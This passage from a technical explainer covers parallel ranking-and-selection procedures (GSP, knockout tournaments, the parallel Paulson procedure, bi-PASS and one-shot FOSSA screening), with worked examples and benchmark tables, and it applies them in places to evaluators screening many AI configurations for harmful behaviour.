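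An overhead of 18 seconds would hardly matter if each run were an AI agent working for ten minutes, but waiting for the slowest worker could matter much more. Ni and colleagues tested this by making run times vary widely, with a few very long runs. To their surprise, neither version became much slower. They suggest that the variation averaged out because each processor handled at least 50 candidates with about 200 runs each per step. If the standard deviation of a single run time is 2.5 times its mean, the total for 10,000 runs varies by only about 2.5%. An evaluator with 12,000 configurations and 1,000 workers might give each worker just 12 runs per step. The total would then vary by about 70%, and most workers would spend much of their time waiting.

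### When a processor fails

Hadoop's advantage is that it can continue after a processor fails. Its master regularly checks the workers, and if one stops responding, it gives the task to another. The file system keeps copies of the data on several machines, so a single failure does not destroy results. The MPI version has no such protection, so if a worker fails, the program may crash and leave no interim results. Besides hardware faults, a worker may fail because the cluster takes its processor away for a more urgent job.

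Ni and colleagues never saw a failure on the cluster they used, so Hadoop's protection against failures only added overhead. They expect it to be more useful on cheap cloud machines, where the lower price may make up for the slower program. An MPI user can also add protection by saving the procedure's state at intervals and restarting from the last saved point.

This protection is more valuable when a job uses more processor-hours. Suppose each processor fails once every 10,000 hours on average. The million-design test with MPI used about 35 processor-hours, so the chance of any failure was only about 0.4%. An AI evaluation that runs 1,000 workers for three days uses 72,000 worker-hours. It would have about seven failures on average, and the chance of none is less than 0.1%.

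Replacing failed runs can bias the results. The Hadoop version largely avoids this because it stores the state of each candidate's random-number stream with its results, so a repeated task starts from the same random numbers and should produce the same scores. An evaluator often cannot repeat an agent's run exactly, however, so a replacement may be shorter and less harmful than the run that failed.

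Hadoop also treats any task that exceeds a time limit as failed, so Ni and colleagues had to cap their random run times below that limit. Someone evaluating AI agents would have to set the limit above the longest run allowed, so that the system does not replace slow runs with faster ones.

A third version of GSP uses Spark, a newer system that offers similar protection against failures but keeps most data in memory. Spark can also compare candidates with the shared leaders in one operation, while Hadoop needs a separate map-and-reduce step. The program has fewer than 400 lines, less than an eighth of the length of the MPI version. It ran closer to the speed of the MPI version than the Hadoop version did, and Ni and colleagues call it a good compromise between efficiency and protection against failures. GSP has also served as a benchmark for newer procedures. Pei, Nelson and Hunter (2020)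 used it as the state of the art when they tested bi-PASS on up to 216,600 candidates.

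## Knockout tournaments and other ways to make fewer comparisons

GSP skips most comparisons, but its boundary still widens as the number of candidates grows. Zhong and Hong avoid this by comparing the best candidate with only a few others, an idea they took from tennis. The men's singles at the 2018 French Open had 128 players, but the champion had to win only seven matches. There were 127 matches in total, so players averaged fewer than two each.

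Their procedure works in rounds:

1. Pair the remaining candidates at random. If the number is odd, the one left over goes straight to the next round.
2. Play a match between the two candidates in each pair by applying KN to just those two.
3. Send the winners to the next round and drop the losers for good.
4. Repeat until one candidate remains.

The tournament limits the best candidate's probability of losing its match in round r to α/2ʳ. The candidate plays at most one match per round, so its total probability of elimination is at most α/2 + α/4 + α/8 + …, which never exceeds α, however many candidates there are. The limit is loosest in the early rounds because most of the matches take place there.

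### A bracket of eight

Suppose α = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and every candidate has a known standard deviation of 0.2. With two candidates in a match, KN's constant a becomes ln(1/(2αᵣ)) in round r, where αᵣ = α/2ʳ. Each candidate then needs at most 4aσ²/δ² runs, which is 192 in the first round, 237 in the second and 281 in the third. The table assumes, as before, that the gaps between sample means always equal the true gaps.

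| Round | Worker | Match (true means) | Runs of each | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (0.62) v 2 (0.30) | 14 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 (0.50) v 4 (0.45) | 64 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 (0.55) v 8 (0.40) | 28 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 (0.31) v 7 (0.30) | 137 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 (0.62) v 3 (0.50) | 41 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 (0.55) v 6 (0.31) | 23 | 5 |
| 3 | either | 1 (0.62) v 5 (0.55) | 74 | 1 |

Candidate 1 wins after 762 runs. More than a third of those runs go to the match between candidates 6 and 7, although neither has any chance of winning the tournament.

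The procedure discards earlier results and takes new samples for each match, because a candidate that has just won was probably a little lucky and KN's guarantee for the next match does not allow for that.

### Why the total grows only linearly

If k is a power of two, k/2ʳ⁻¹ candidates take part in round r. Each needs at most

(4σ²/δ²) × [ln(1/α) + (r − 1) ln 2] + 1

runs. From one round to the next, the number of candidates halves, while the maximum per candidate rises only by a fixed amount. To add up the rounds, we need two sums. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … equals 2, and so does 0 + 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …, in which each term is weighted by r − 1. The total is therefore at most

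k × [8σ² ln(2/α)/δ² + 2].

Zhong and Hong's theorem for known variances gives a bound twice as large, because it also covers lists whose length is not a power of two. The bracketed part of the expression does not contain k, so the procedure is rate-optimal.

With σ = 1, δ = 0.25 and α = 0.05, the formula gives a maximum of 474 runs per candidate. KN's maximum was 442 for 100 candidates and 884 for 100,000, so the tournament has the lower maximum from about 165 candidates upward. In the slippage test described earlier, however, the tournament used fewer runs than KN only with 100,000 candidates. One reason is that almost every match in that test is between two equally weak candidates, which takes far longer to settle than a comparison with the best. The discarded results also add to the total.

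With unknown variances, each match begins with n₀ runs of both candidates. KN's maximum then grows by a factor of at most about 2^(2/(n₀−1)) per round, apart from a constant. The sum over rounds stays finite if this factor is below 2, which requires n₀ to be at least 4. Zhong and Hong's theorem requires this too, and assumes that the variance of the difference between any two candidates is bounded.

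The constant in this theorem is very loose. For σ = 1, δ = 0.1 and n₀ = 20, the bound is about 83,000 runs per candidate, while adding up KN's actual maximums gives about 3,700 if the variance estimates are accurate. Zhong and Hong tested the procedure with these settings, placing the rivals between δ and 15δ below the best. It used 816 runs per candidate for 100 candidates and 916 for a million, which is good evidence that the total number of runs grows almost linearly with the number of candidates in practice.

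Knockouts also scale linearly in other fields. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) proves that when each observation compares two items, the number of comparisons in a knockout grows linearly with the number of items. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that generating N answers with a model and picking one by knockout, with K comparisons per match, takes at most (K + 1)N model calls.

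### The guarantee and the price of a stronger one

The basic tournament guarantees only PCS. As with KN, the best candidate can lose to a slightly worse one, which can then lose to one slightly worse still, so the final winner can be more than δ below the best.

Zhong and Hong's PGS version prevents this by dividing δ as well as α among the rounds. The first round gets δ/4, the second three quarters of that, and so on, so that the losses along any chain add up to at most δ. The maximum number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the indifference zone, so reducing the zone by a quarter multiplies that maximum by 16/9, or about 1.78, even before the error allowance shrinks. The total remains linear in k because this factor is less than 2 and the field halves each round. But the upper bound rises from 16σ² ln(2/α)/δ² to 1,152σ² ln(256/α)/δ² runs per candidate, leaving out a small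 constant. For α = 0.05, this is about 167 times as high.

### Matches on separate workers

A tournament needs very little communication. The master divides the list among the workers at the start, and each worker plays all the matches within its share and reports only its local winner. In the bracket above, worker 1 handles candidates 1 to 4 and worker 2 handles 5 to 8, and they need no contact before the final. Each match needs one comparison per pair of runs, which is done by the worker that made the runs.

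One worker does both candidates' runs in a fixed order, so short runs cannot overtake long ones within a match. This avoids the bias from early results without storing scores and waiting.

Candidates can also share random inputs easily, since each match can use its own random-number stream for both. If two candidates have the same variance σ² and their results have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference between their results is 2σ²(1 − ρ). In the test with a million candidates, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 cut the total number of runs from 916 million to 461 million, and raising it to 0.75 cut the total to 233 million. An AI evaluator might get part of this benefit by giving both configurations in a match the same tasks.

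A long match delays only the worker running it, but the final can't start until every worker has finished. In the example, worker 1 finishes after 238 runs and worker 2 after 376. If each run were a ten-minute agent task, the match between candidates 6 and 7 alone would take almost 46 hours, and worker 1 would be idle for 23 hours before the final. Zhong and Hong point out that other programs can use a worker once it has found its local winner. They considered seeding the candidates to balance the work, but with unknown variances and shared random inputs this would require a variance estimate for every pair.

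### Larger matches and a different final

Zhong and Hong's practical version, KT⁺, makes two changes. First, it puts more than two candidates into a match, so that each match is more likely to include a strong candidate that can eliminate the weak ones. If worker 2 put candidates 5, 6, 7 and 8 into a single match, candidate 5 would eliminate the other three after about 125 runs in total, instead of 376. The drawback is that the maximum number of runs per candidate rises, from 192 to 263 in this match, because KN must divide the match's error allowance among three rivals. Zhong and Hong suggest fewer than 30 candidates per match for lists of up to about 100,000, and 50 for longer lists.

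Second, KT⁺ replaces the final rounds, when most workers in an ordinary bracket would be idle, with Rinott's rule. Each worker runs its own local winner as many times as the rule requires, and the master picks the one with the highest mean. The total number of runs can therefore rise with the number of workers. If there were as many workers as candidates, KT⁺ would be the same as Rinott's rule.

In *Reference alternatives based knockout-tournament procedure for ranking and selection*, Zhong, Du and colleagues (2025) address the problem of weak pairs by choosing a reference candidate in each round and adding it to every match. They report that a good choice of reference reduces both the runs per match and the number of matches.

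### Tests against GSP and Rinott's rule

Zhong and Hong tested KT⁺ on the same production-line lists that Ni and colleagues used, with δ = 0.1 and 20 first-stage runs. They used Hadoop and Spark on a 48-processor server for the shorter lists and on 480 rented cloud processors for the longest. The run counts below come from the Spark tests.

| Designs | Procedure | Total runs | Spark time | Hadoop time |
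|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,249 | KT⁺ | 0.21 million | 6 s | 68 s |
| 3,249 | GSP | 0.54 million | 15 s | 852 s |
| 3,249 | KT⁺, PGS version | 0.90 million | 40 s | 101 s |
| 3,249 | Rinott | 2.3 million | 39 s | 101 s |
| 1,016,127 | KT⁺ | 323 million | 624 s | 760 s |
| 1,016,127 | GSP | 696 million | 1,254 s | 8,306 s |

KT⁺ was much faster than GSP on Hadoop, where every exchange between processors is slow. On the longest list, the cloud bill was about $7 for KT⁺ and $76 for GSP. On Spark, it was $6 for KT⁺ and $11 for GSP.

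The comparison favours KT⁺ in two ways. First, KT⁺ guarantees only PCS, and only under a condition that near-ties violate on all these lists. It still made a good selection in all 100 trials on the shortest list, but the version that guarantees a good selection used more runs than GSP and took longer on Spark. Second, the small first stage hurt GSP, whose boundary widens when variance estimates are poor. With 50 first-stage runs, Zhong and colleagues later measured 428 million runs for GSP on the longest list, and Ni and colleagues had reported about 320 million.

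A simpler bracket, which gave both candidates 45 runs per match and picked the one with the higher mean, made a good selection in only 88% or 89% of trials. It also used more runs than KT⁺, so the sequential matches are worth the extra complexity.

Adding processors does not always reduce the number of runs. With 57,624 designs and 480 processors, KT⁺ needed more runs than GSP because so many local winners entered the final, but it still finished sooner. Zhong and Hong also varied the simulations' warm-up period from 0.5 to 1.5 times its usual length. On 48 processors, this raised the time for 57,624 designs only from 124 to 129 seconds. AI agents' run times can vary far more than these simulations' did.

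### One opponent instead of all pairs

Zhong and colleagues keep all surviving candidates in a single contest and instead find a cheaper way to compare them. They start from Paulson's procedure of 1964, which resembles KN. After t runs of each survivor, it eliminates candidate i if, for some survivor j,

t(X̄ᵢ − X̄ⱼ) < −h²Sᵢⱼ² + λt,

where λ is the slope of the boundary, usually δ/2, and

h² = (n₀ − 1)/(4(δ − λ)) × [((k − 1)/α)^(2/(n₀−1)) − 1].

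If the candidates are independent, Sᵢ² + Sⱼ² can replace Sᵢⱼ², the variance of the differences. Dividing by t and moving everything about i to the left gives

X̄ᵢ + h²Sᵢ²/t < (X̄ⱼ − h²Sⱼ²/t) + λ.

The left side is an upper score for i, and the expression in brackets is a lower score for j. Some rival therefore eliminates candidate i exactly when the rival with the highest lower score does. The procedure needs to find only that rival and compare every other candidate with it.

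For example, take 1,000 candidates with δ = 0.1, λ = 0.05, α = 0.05 and n₀ = 50, which makes h² about 122. After 100 runs, three of them have these scores:

| Candidate | Mean | First-stage standard deviation | Lower score | Upper score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.490 | 0.710 |
| Q | 0.58 | 0.1 | 0.568 | 0.592 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.451 | 0.549 |

If Q has the highest lower score, every other candidate needs an upper score of at least 0.568 + 0.05 = 0.618 to stay. P stays and R is eliminated. P has a higher mean than Q, but its results are too noisy to have eliminated R. The procedure exempts the chosen opponent, here Q, from the test, so it always stays.

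For a million candidates, this takes about a million comparisons per round instead of 500 billion, and the master stores one variance per candidate instead of one per pair. The workers can share this work. Each finds the highest lower score in its own group, and the master sends the highest of these back to all of them. But the method cannot use shared random inputs, because the variance of the difference between two candidates would no longer split into one part for each. Zhong and colleagues note that the same shortcut works for KN.

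### Fewer messages and a faster finish

The parallel Paulson procedure, or PPP, also reduces the number of messages. In each round, the master divides the surviving candidates into one group per worker, and each worker runs every candidate in its group once before reporting. Unlike GSP, which batches many runs of one candidate, PPP can still eliminate a candidate after every run.

The drawback is that all workers wait for the slowest one in each round. Zhong and colleagues measured both effects with 57,624 designs, one master and three workers. When all four processors were in one computer, a round took about 33 seconds whether the master handed out runs singly or in groups. When the master was in a different computer from the workers, a round took 111 seconds with single runs and 34 seconds with groups.

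Once the number of survivors is no greater than the number of workers, PPP no longer compares them after every round. Each worker simulates one survivor until it reaches the maximum number of runs, and the master picks the highest mean. KN could not safely do the same, because its guarantee requires that the timing of comparisons between two candidates depend only on their own past results, and the final stage starts when enough other candidates have been eliminated. Paulson's bound covers the chance that the path ever crosses the boundary, so it holds regardless of the timing, but it requires a larger triangle than KN's.

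PPP guarantees PCS. A second version, PAC-PPP, guarantees PGS by adding δ to the lag that the rule tolerates. With λ = δ/2, the tolerated lag never falls below δ/2, so near-ties usually reach the final stage. Zhong and colleagues tested both versions with MPI on 3,249 designs and 48 processors, with δ = 0.1 and 50 first-stage runs, and averaged the results over 100 trials.

| Procedure | Total runs | Time | Utilization |
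|---|---|---|---|
| PPP | 404,000 | 17 s | 94% |
| PAC-PPP | 418,000 | 18 s | 95% |
| Vector-filling KN | 212,000 | 26 s | 33% |
| GSP, batches of 100 | 468,000 | 23 s | 86% |

Vector filling needed by far the fewest runs, but its comparisons took almost 17 seconds, while PPP's took 4 milliseconds. PPP's extra runs probably come mostly from taking up to 48 survivors to the maximum. If each run took minutes, vector filling's fewer runs would matter more than its comparison time.

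PAC-PPP's lead over GSP was smaller on longer lists. With 1,016,127 designs and 96 processors, PAC-PPP took 403 million runs and 8,920 seconds, against 428 million runs and 9,380 seconds for GSP. The uncertainty ranges of the two times overlap, since there were only five trials. GSP spent almost 200 times as much processor time on comparisons as PAC-PPP, but comparisons were still less than 1% of GSP's total, so reducing them could save little time.

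### When a bracket is a poor choice

A bracket finds one winner and does not rank the rest. In a random bracket of eight, the second-best candidate is in the same half as the best with probability 3/7, which approaches one half as the list grows. When they share a half, the second-best cannot reach the final, and if they meet in the first round, it is eliminated after only a few runs. A risk evaluator who wants to know about both dangerous configurations would see only one. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* lists finding the top m candidates, or those above a threshold, as separate forms of the problem.

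The bracket also narrows the search for the second-best candidate. If the better candidate won every match, the second-best can only have lost to the best, so it must be among the winner's opponents. In the example, these are candidates 2, 3 and 5. With 100,000 candidates, the winner would have at most 17 opponents, and the evaluator could test them again. The tournament's guarantee does not cover this second search, which would need its own error allowance for the second-best candidate's earlier matches.

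Brackets are also a poor choice when each run takes a lot of time or money, because they discard results after every match. With 12,000 AI configurations, two per match and 20 first-stage runs for each, the first stages alone would take about 480,000 runs, twice as many as KN's first stage. Matches of 20 would reduce this to about 253,000. Even then, an evaluator without the budget to finish the tournament needs a different design, such as the fixed-budget bracket in *Solving Large-Scale Fixed-Budget Ranking and Selection Problems*.

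## Comparing candidates with a moving standard and keeping a set of survivors

KN, GSP and the tournaments each select a single winner. Pei, Nelson and Hunter (2018) argue in *A New Framework for Parallel Ranking & Selection Using an Adaptive Standard* that this is often the wrong goal when the list of candidates is very long. They propose testing each candidate on its own against a standard, a number that rises as weak candidates drop out, and returning every candidate that survives.

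### The case against guarantees about one winner

PCS, like PGS, is a family-wise guarantee, which means it covers a whole family of comparisons at once. The best candidate must survive its comparisons with all its rivals, so KN needs more runs per candidate when the list is longer.

Pei and colleagues also object on computational grounds. A procedure can identify the best candidate only by comparing candidates with each other. To keep those comparisons valid, processors often have to wait for each other's results, which reduces the benefit of each added processor.

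Their alternative is to limit the share of good candidates that the procedure loses on average. Let G be the set of good candidates, however the user defines "good". The expected false elimination rate is

EFER = (expected number of candidates in G that the procedure ever eliminates) / (number of candidates in G).

With 200 good candidates and an EFER of at most 5%, the procedure eliminates at most 10 of them on average. It can guarantee this by keeping each good candidate's risk of elimination at or below 5%, because the expected number of losses is the sum of the 200 risks, which is at most 200 × 0.05 = 10. This holds even if the candidates' results depend on each other. The 5% limit does not depend on the total number of candidates, so no test has to become stricter when the list grows from a thousand to a million.

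However, procedures with the same EFER can differ greatly in how often they keep every good candidate. If each of 200 good candidates has an independent 5% risk of elimination, the chance of keeping them all is about 1 in 28,500. A procedure that eliminates none of them in 95% of evaluations and all 200 in the other 5% has the same EFER.

### What defenders of PCS and PGS can reply

Under a family-wise guarantee, the number of runs per candidate grows slowly with the length of the list. With known variances, making the list 1,000 times longer only doubles KN's maximum number of runs per candidate, and the knockout tournament's maximum does not depend on the list's length. In GSP, workers can also share most of the comparisons. A limit on EFER does not help a user who can build only one production line and so must choose a single design.

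The two kinds of guarantee are also similar when only one candidate is good. An EFER of at most 5% then means that this candidate survives with probability at least 95%, as it would under a 95% PCS guarantee. The main version of Pei and colleagues' procedure counts a candidate as good only if its mean equals the best, so this applies whenever the best candidate is unique. PCS also requires the procedure to eliminate every other candidate, while Pei and colleagues let it stop with any number of survivors. Their argument is therefore most convincing for users who can do something with several survivors, such as testing them further or choosing among them on other grounds.

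### Testing each candidate against a known standard

Suppose first that the user knows the standard, μ\*. After n runs of candidate i, let τ = n/Sᵢ², which is one divided by the estimated variance of its sample mean. The procedure eliminates the candidate if

τ(X̄ᵢ − μ\*) ≤ −√( [c + ln(τ + 1)] (τ + 1) ).

This boundary comes from Fan, Hong and Nelson's 2016 work on selection without an indifference zone. A candidate whose mean is at least μ\* has a probability of at most α of crossing it, however long the runs continue. A candidate below μ\* eventually crosses it, because its lag on the left side grows in proportion to τ, while the boundary grows only slightly faster than √τ.

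The constant c depends on α and on how well the first stage estimates the variance, but not on the number of candidates. If the variance is known, the probability of ever crossing is at most e^(−c/2), so c = 6 is enough for α = 0.05.

No test uses another candidate's results, so the workers never need to wait for each other. The user can also stop at any time, because a limit on all eliminations that could ever happen also covers those made so far.

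### Estimating the standard from the survivors

The user rarely knows a suitable standard, so Parallel Adaptive Survivor Selection (PASS) estimates one during the runs. This standard can be the best mean, the mean of the b-th best candidate, or the lower of that mean and a fixed value. With the third option, the good candidates are the top b and any others that reach the fixed value.

The version called bi-PASS, short for bisection PASS, aims for the best mean. Its standard is the average of the survivors' sample means:

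1. The workers run every candidate n₀ times, and the master calculates the average of all the sample means.
2. The master takes the candidate at the front of a queue and tests it against the current average. If the candidate fails, the master eliminates it and recalculates the average.
3. If the candidate passes, the next free worker runs another batch of it.
4. When the batch is done, the master updates the candidate's mean and the average, then returns the candidate to the queue.

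This example uses the five candidates from the beginning, with true means of 0.62 (A), 0.61 (B), 0.50 (C), 0.45 (D) and 0.30 (E), a known standard deviation of 0.2, c = 6 and 20 first-stage runs. The table assumes that every sample mean equals the true mean.

| Survivors | Standard | Next to go | Lag behind the standard | Runs of it by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.496 | E | 0.196 | 20 |
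| A, B, C, D | 0.545 | D | 0.095 | 59 |
| A, B, C | 0.577 | C | 0.077 | 94 |
| A, B | 0.615 | B | 0.005 | about 31,300 |

Each elimination raises the average, which makes the next candidate easier to eliminate. A user who stops after C is eliminated has used 361 runs and keeps A and B. KN reached the same pair after 208 runs in its own idealised example, so bi-PASS has no advantage on a list this short. The bi-PASS standard lies below the best mean, so every weak candidate trails it by less than it trails the best candidate. In the last step, B trails A by 0.01 but trails the average of the two by only 0.005, so eliminating B takes about four times as many runs as it would with A's true mean as the standard.

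The advantage comes with long lists, because KN's constant grows with the length of the list and c does not. The highest of a million sample means is very likely an overestimate, which KN has to allow for, but their average contains hardly any noise.

The comparisons also take little computation. A round with k survivors needs k tests against a single number, the average, which the master can update from a running total. The parallel Paulson procedure also makes one comparison per candidate, but it must first find the strongest opponent, and it still divides its error allowance among all the rivals.

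### What the proofs cover

Pei and colleagues first prove that any moving standard that never rises above the target keeps EFER at or below α after any number of runs, because a lower standard only makes the tests more lenient. If such a standard also converges to the target, the procedure eventually eliminates every candidate below the target.

The average of the survivors' true means cannot exceed the target while the best candidate is among them, because an average is never greater than its largest value. But bi-PASS must use sample means, and their average can be too high by chance.

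Another theorem allows for this noise under the simplifying assumptions that all scores are normal with the same known variance σ², all candidates have the same number of runs at every test, and eliminated candidates keep running and stay in the average. The gap between the best candidate's result and the average then has a positive mean in every round and a variance of σ²(k − 1)/k, which is slightly below σ² because the best candidate's own noise is part of the average and partly cancels out. The best candidate's risk of elimination is at most α because the gap has a higher mean and a slightly lower variance than in a test against the candidate's own true mean.

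A practical version of bi-PASS violates these assumptions. It stops running eliminated candidates, which removes many unlucky results from the average and can raise the standard. Its candidates also have different numbers of runs at any moment. Pei and colleagues expect these uneven run numbers to matter less when the list is long, because the standard then averages many results. This protection weakens when few survivors remain.

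### Tests of the moving standard

Pei and colleagues tested bi-PASS on a simulated parallel computer with 100 workers. The 10,000 candidates had true means from 1 to 100, packed more closely towards the top, and α was 0.005. In 2,400 trials bi-PASS never eliminated the best candidate, although α would have allowed about 12 such mistakes.

The experiments also included a version of bi-PASS that knew the best mean from the start, to measure the effect of estimating the standard. With a variance of 1 and batches of 10 runs, bi-PASS kept an average of 13.6 candidates with a small time budget, 4.8 with ten times that budget and 1.9 with a hundred times. The version with the known standard kept 6.7, 2.5 and 1.0, so estimating the standard roughly doubled the number of survivors.

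Large batches did more harm when the budget was small. The small budget allowed about 2 million runs, and a single batch of 100 for every candidate used half of them. At that batch size, bi-PASS kept 132 candidates when the worst ones were first in the queue and 5,710 when the best ones were first. In the second case, the good candidates took up the workers' time, so the weak ones stayed in the average and kept the standard from rising.

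Pei, Nelson and Hunter (2024), in *Parallel Adaptive Survivor Selection*, applied the method to a problem with over 1,100,000 candidates. The journal's version of the abstract gives 21 parallel processors, while the version in an online bibliography gives 20 to 80. The 21 may be one master and 20 workers. Both figures are far below the 1,024 cores that Ni and colleagues used for a list of similar length, but this alone does not show that bi-PASS needs less computation, since a smaller machine can run for longer.

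### bi-PASS, GSP and subset selection compared

In their 2020 comparison, Pei and colleagues ran bi-PASS and GSP on a real cluster with 101 processors. They also tested subset selection, a simpler method that runs every candidate the same number of times, compares all pairs once at the end, and keeps each candidate that no other has clearly beaten.

The first problem was to find the cheapest of 22,500 inventory policies. The best policy cost $106.14 per period, one cent less than the second best. GSP's indifference zone was $1, so the 57 policies within $1 of the best counted as good. All three procedures used about the same number of runs. The second problem was a production line with 216,600 designs. Bi-PASS and GSP ran until every survivor had at least 100 runs, and GSP skipped its final stage. Subset selection was too slow to include. The table gives averages over ten trials.

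| Problem | Procedure | Survivors | Total runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | bi-PASS | 8 | 1.2 million | 46 s |
| Inventory | GSP before its final stage | 580 | 0.5 million | 71 s |
| Inventory | GSP, complete | 1 | 1.2 million | 75 s |
| Inventory | Subset selection | 215 | 1.2 million | 515 s |
| Production line | bi-PASS | 2,280 | 3.9 million | 5,100 s |
| Production line | GSP without its final stage | 3,100 | 5.7 million | 12,100 s |

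On the production line, the first stage took about 2.2 million runs in both procedures. After that, bi-PASS used about half as many runs as GSP and still kept fewer designs.

The running times are weaker evidence. Pei and colleagues wrote all three programs in Python and used a version of GSP in which workers wait for each other between rounds, so they warn that its times may be too long. They also skipped GSP's timing runs, which helped it. Subset selection had to compare up to 253 million pairs of policies. At the 100 million pairs per second assumed earlier, that would take under three seconds, so most of its 515 seconds is probably due to slow code.

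No procedure broke its guarantee in any trial, but ten trials can reveal only high failure rates. A procedure that lost the best candidate 20% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of keeping it in all ten.

The inventory results also show that bi-PASS can be slow to eliminate the last few policies. In one trial, the first 500,000 runs eliminated all but 68 of the 22,500 policies, and the next 500,000 eliminated only 63 more. GSP, by contrast, went from 580 policies to one in about four seconds, although it chose the unique best policy in only two of the ten trials. Its guarantee covered only finding a policy within $1 of the best, and it did so in every trial. Narrowing this indifference zone to one cent would have increased the runs required by Rinott's rule 10,000-fold.

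bi-PASS also leaves workers idle once there are fewer survivors than workers, because only one worker at a time runs each candidate. Pei and colleagues accordingly doubt that it is a good way to finish. A user who needs one winner could use bi-PASS to shorten the list and then apply Rinott's rule to the survivors. The simplest safe way is to divide α between the two steps and start the second with fresh runs, since the survivors' earlier results are probably a little too good.

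### Four guarantees for a retained set

*Screening Simulated Systems for Optimization* (Zhao, Gatica and Eckman, 2023) compares four guarantees about what the returned set contains. The table shows what each one means for a list with 200 good candidates (those within δ of the best) and α = 0.05.

| Guarantee | What it requires | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Set-wise PGS | All 200 survive together with probability at least 95% | Losing one or more in up to 5% of evaluations |
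| System-wise PGS | Each of the 200 survives with probability at least 95% | Losing a few in almost every evaluation |
| EFER | At least 190 survive on average | Losing the same 10 every time |
| Probability of good inclusion (PGI) | At least one survives with probability at least 95% | Losing 199 every time |

Each guarantee implies the ones below it, and all four are the same if there is only one good candidate.

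PGI is enough for a user who will go on to select a single winner, because that step needs only one good survivor. It is also easy to obtain, because if the user stops a suitable sequential procedure with a PGS guarantee early, the candidates still in contention will include a good one with the required probability. EFER suits a user who wants to keep a large share of the good candidates and can tolerate losing some.

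A user who must not miss any dangerous candidates needs the set-wise guarantee. EFER allows a procedure to miss the same ten dangerous candidates in every evaluation, perhaps because their results are unusually noisy. System-wise PGS rules this out, but with 200 dangerous candidates it would still allow ten misses on average. The system-wise guarantee is adequate for a user who only needs to know that one particular candidate had a fair chance of being found.

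The definition of "good" matters as much as the choice of guarantee. If the most dangerous candidate has a harm score of 0.60 and δ is 0.05, a candidate with a score of 0.50 does not count as good, and a procedure can discard it without violating even the set-wise guarantee. Someone who considers any score above 0.10 dangerous should define good candidates as those that score above that fixed value. Because the standard is then known in advance, each candidate needs only its own test.

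With a fixed standard, the stronger guarantee requires several times as many runs. Suppose there are 12,000 candidates with known variances, and each gets a fixed number of runs and one test. An error rate of 5% per candidate allows a dangerous candidate's sample mean to fall 1.645 standard errors below the limit before the test eliminates it. To keep every dangerous candidate with 95% confidence overall, the Bonferroni correction lowers the error rate to about 1 in 240,000 per candidate, which raises the allowance to about 4.46 standard errors. Bringing the allowance back to its original size then takes about seven times as many runs. Pei and colleagues want to avoid this family-wise penalty, but a user who must not miss any dangerous candidate still needs most of the extra runs.

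According to Zhao and colleagues, the user can fix only two of the confidence level, the total number of runs and the size of the returned set. With 95% confidence and a fixed number of runs, for example, the set may be large. All four guarantees concern only the loss of good candidates, so a procedure that eliminates nothing satisfies them all. Other procedures guarantee that the set contains only good candidates, but then the set may be empty.

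### One-shot screening for acceptability

Adaptive procedures such as bi-PASS save runs by dropping weak candidates early. One-shot methods make all their runs before screening. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, bi-PASS did better than a one-shot method when most candidates were clearly inferior. However, one-shot methods are easier to spread over processors, and they work on results the user already has.

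*One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability* (Zhao and Eckman, 2026) gives a general method called OSSA. The user defines which candidates would be acceptable if all true means were known, then calculates a confidence region, a set of possible combinations of means that contains the true combination with probability at least 1 − α. OSSA keeps a candidate if it would be acceptable under at least one combination in the region.

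If the region contains the true means, then every acceptable candidate is acceptable under at least one set of means in the region, so OSSA keeps them all. The region contains the true means with probability at least 1 − α, which gives the set-wise guarantee. If the user builds a separate region for testing each candidate, the same argument gives the system-wise guarantee.

The simplest form, called FOSSA, gives each candidate its own confidence interval. Suppose the highest mean is best and the intervals are 0.55 to 0.75 for P, 0.50 to 0.60 for Q and 0.30 to 0.48 for R. FOSSA keeps Q because Q's mean could be 0.60 and P's could be 0.55. It eliminates R because R's upper limit is below P's lower limit. As in the parallel Paulson procedure, the program compares each candidate only with the highest lower limit, so the work is linear in the number of candidates. If the candidates are independent,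 each interval needs a confidence level of (1 − α)^(1/k).

Workers can also screen separate groups and send only their survivors to the master. The final set is the same as if one processor had screened the whole list, because the candidate with the highest lower limit always survives its own group. However, the intervals must be calculated for all k candidates, not for the smaller groups.

The same procedure works with several scores. For example, an evaluator might want the most harmful AI configuration among those that cost less than $2 per run. FOSSA then eliminates a configuration if its cost is clearly above the limit, or if another configuration is clearly more harmful and its cost is clearly below the limit. Alternatively, the user can keep all the Pareto-optimal candidates, which are those for which no other candidate is at least as good on all scores and better on at least one.

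### How well one-shot screening worked

Zhao and Eckman tested FOSSA on 1,001 ways of dividing 20 waiting spaces among the ten stations of a simulated queueing network. They ran each design 50 times and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with α = 0.05.

In the first test, the goal was to minimise the servers' idle time while keeping the average wait at or below 7.5 time units. FOSSA kept the one optimal design in all 1,000 trials. It returned about 54 designs in the set-wise version and 51 in the system-wise version, so the stronger set-wise guarantee added only about three designs. BootComp, an existing method based on resampling the data, returned 12 designs on average but included the optimal one in only 95 trials. Zhao and Eckman had modified BootComp for this test, and it has no proven guarantee of this kind, but the result shows that a short list of good designs can easily leave out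 the best one.

The goal in the second test was to find the 72 designs that were Pareto-optimal on waiting time and idle time. FOSSA again kept them all in every trial, but its set still contained about 740 of the 1,001 designs. Many designs were close to the Pareto-optimal ones, and 50 runs were too few to tell them apart. A competing method, GSPRT, kept 677 designs and also lost none of the 72. GSPRT took about 33 seconds per trial on 48 cores, while FOSSA took 8 milliseconds on a personal computer.

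FOSSA succeeded 1,000 times out of 1,000, above its 95% target, which suggests that it keeps more candidates than necessary. This is the safer error for a user who must not miss anything, but every extra survivor needs further testing.

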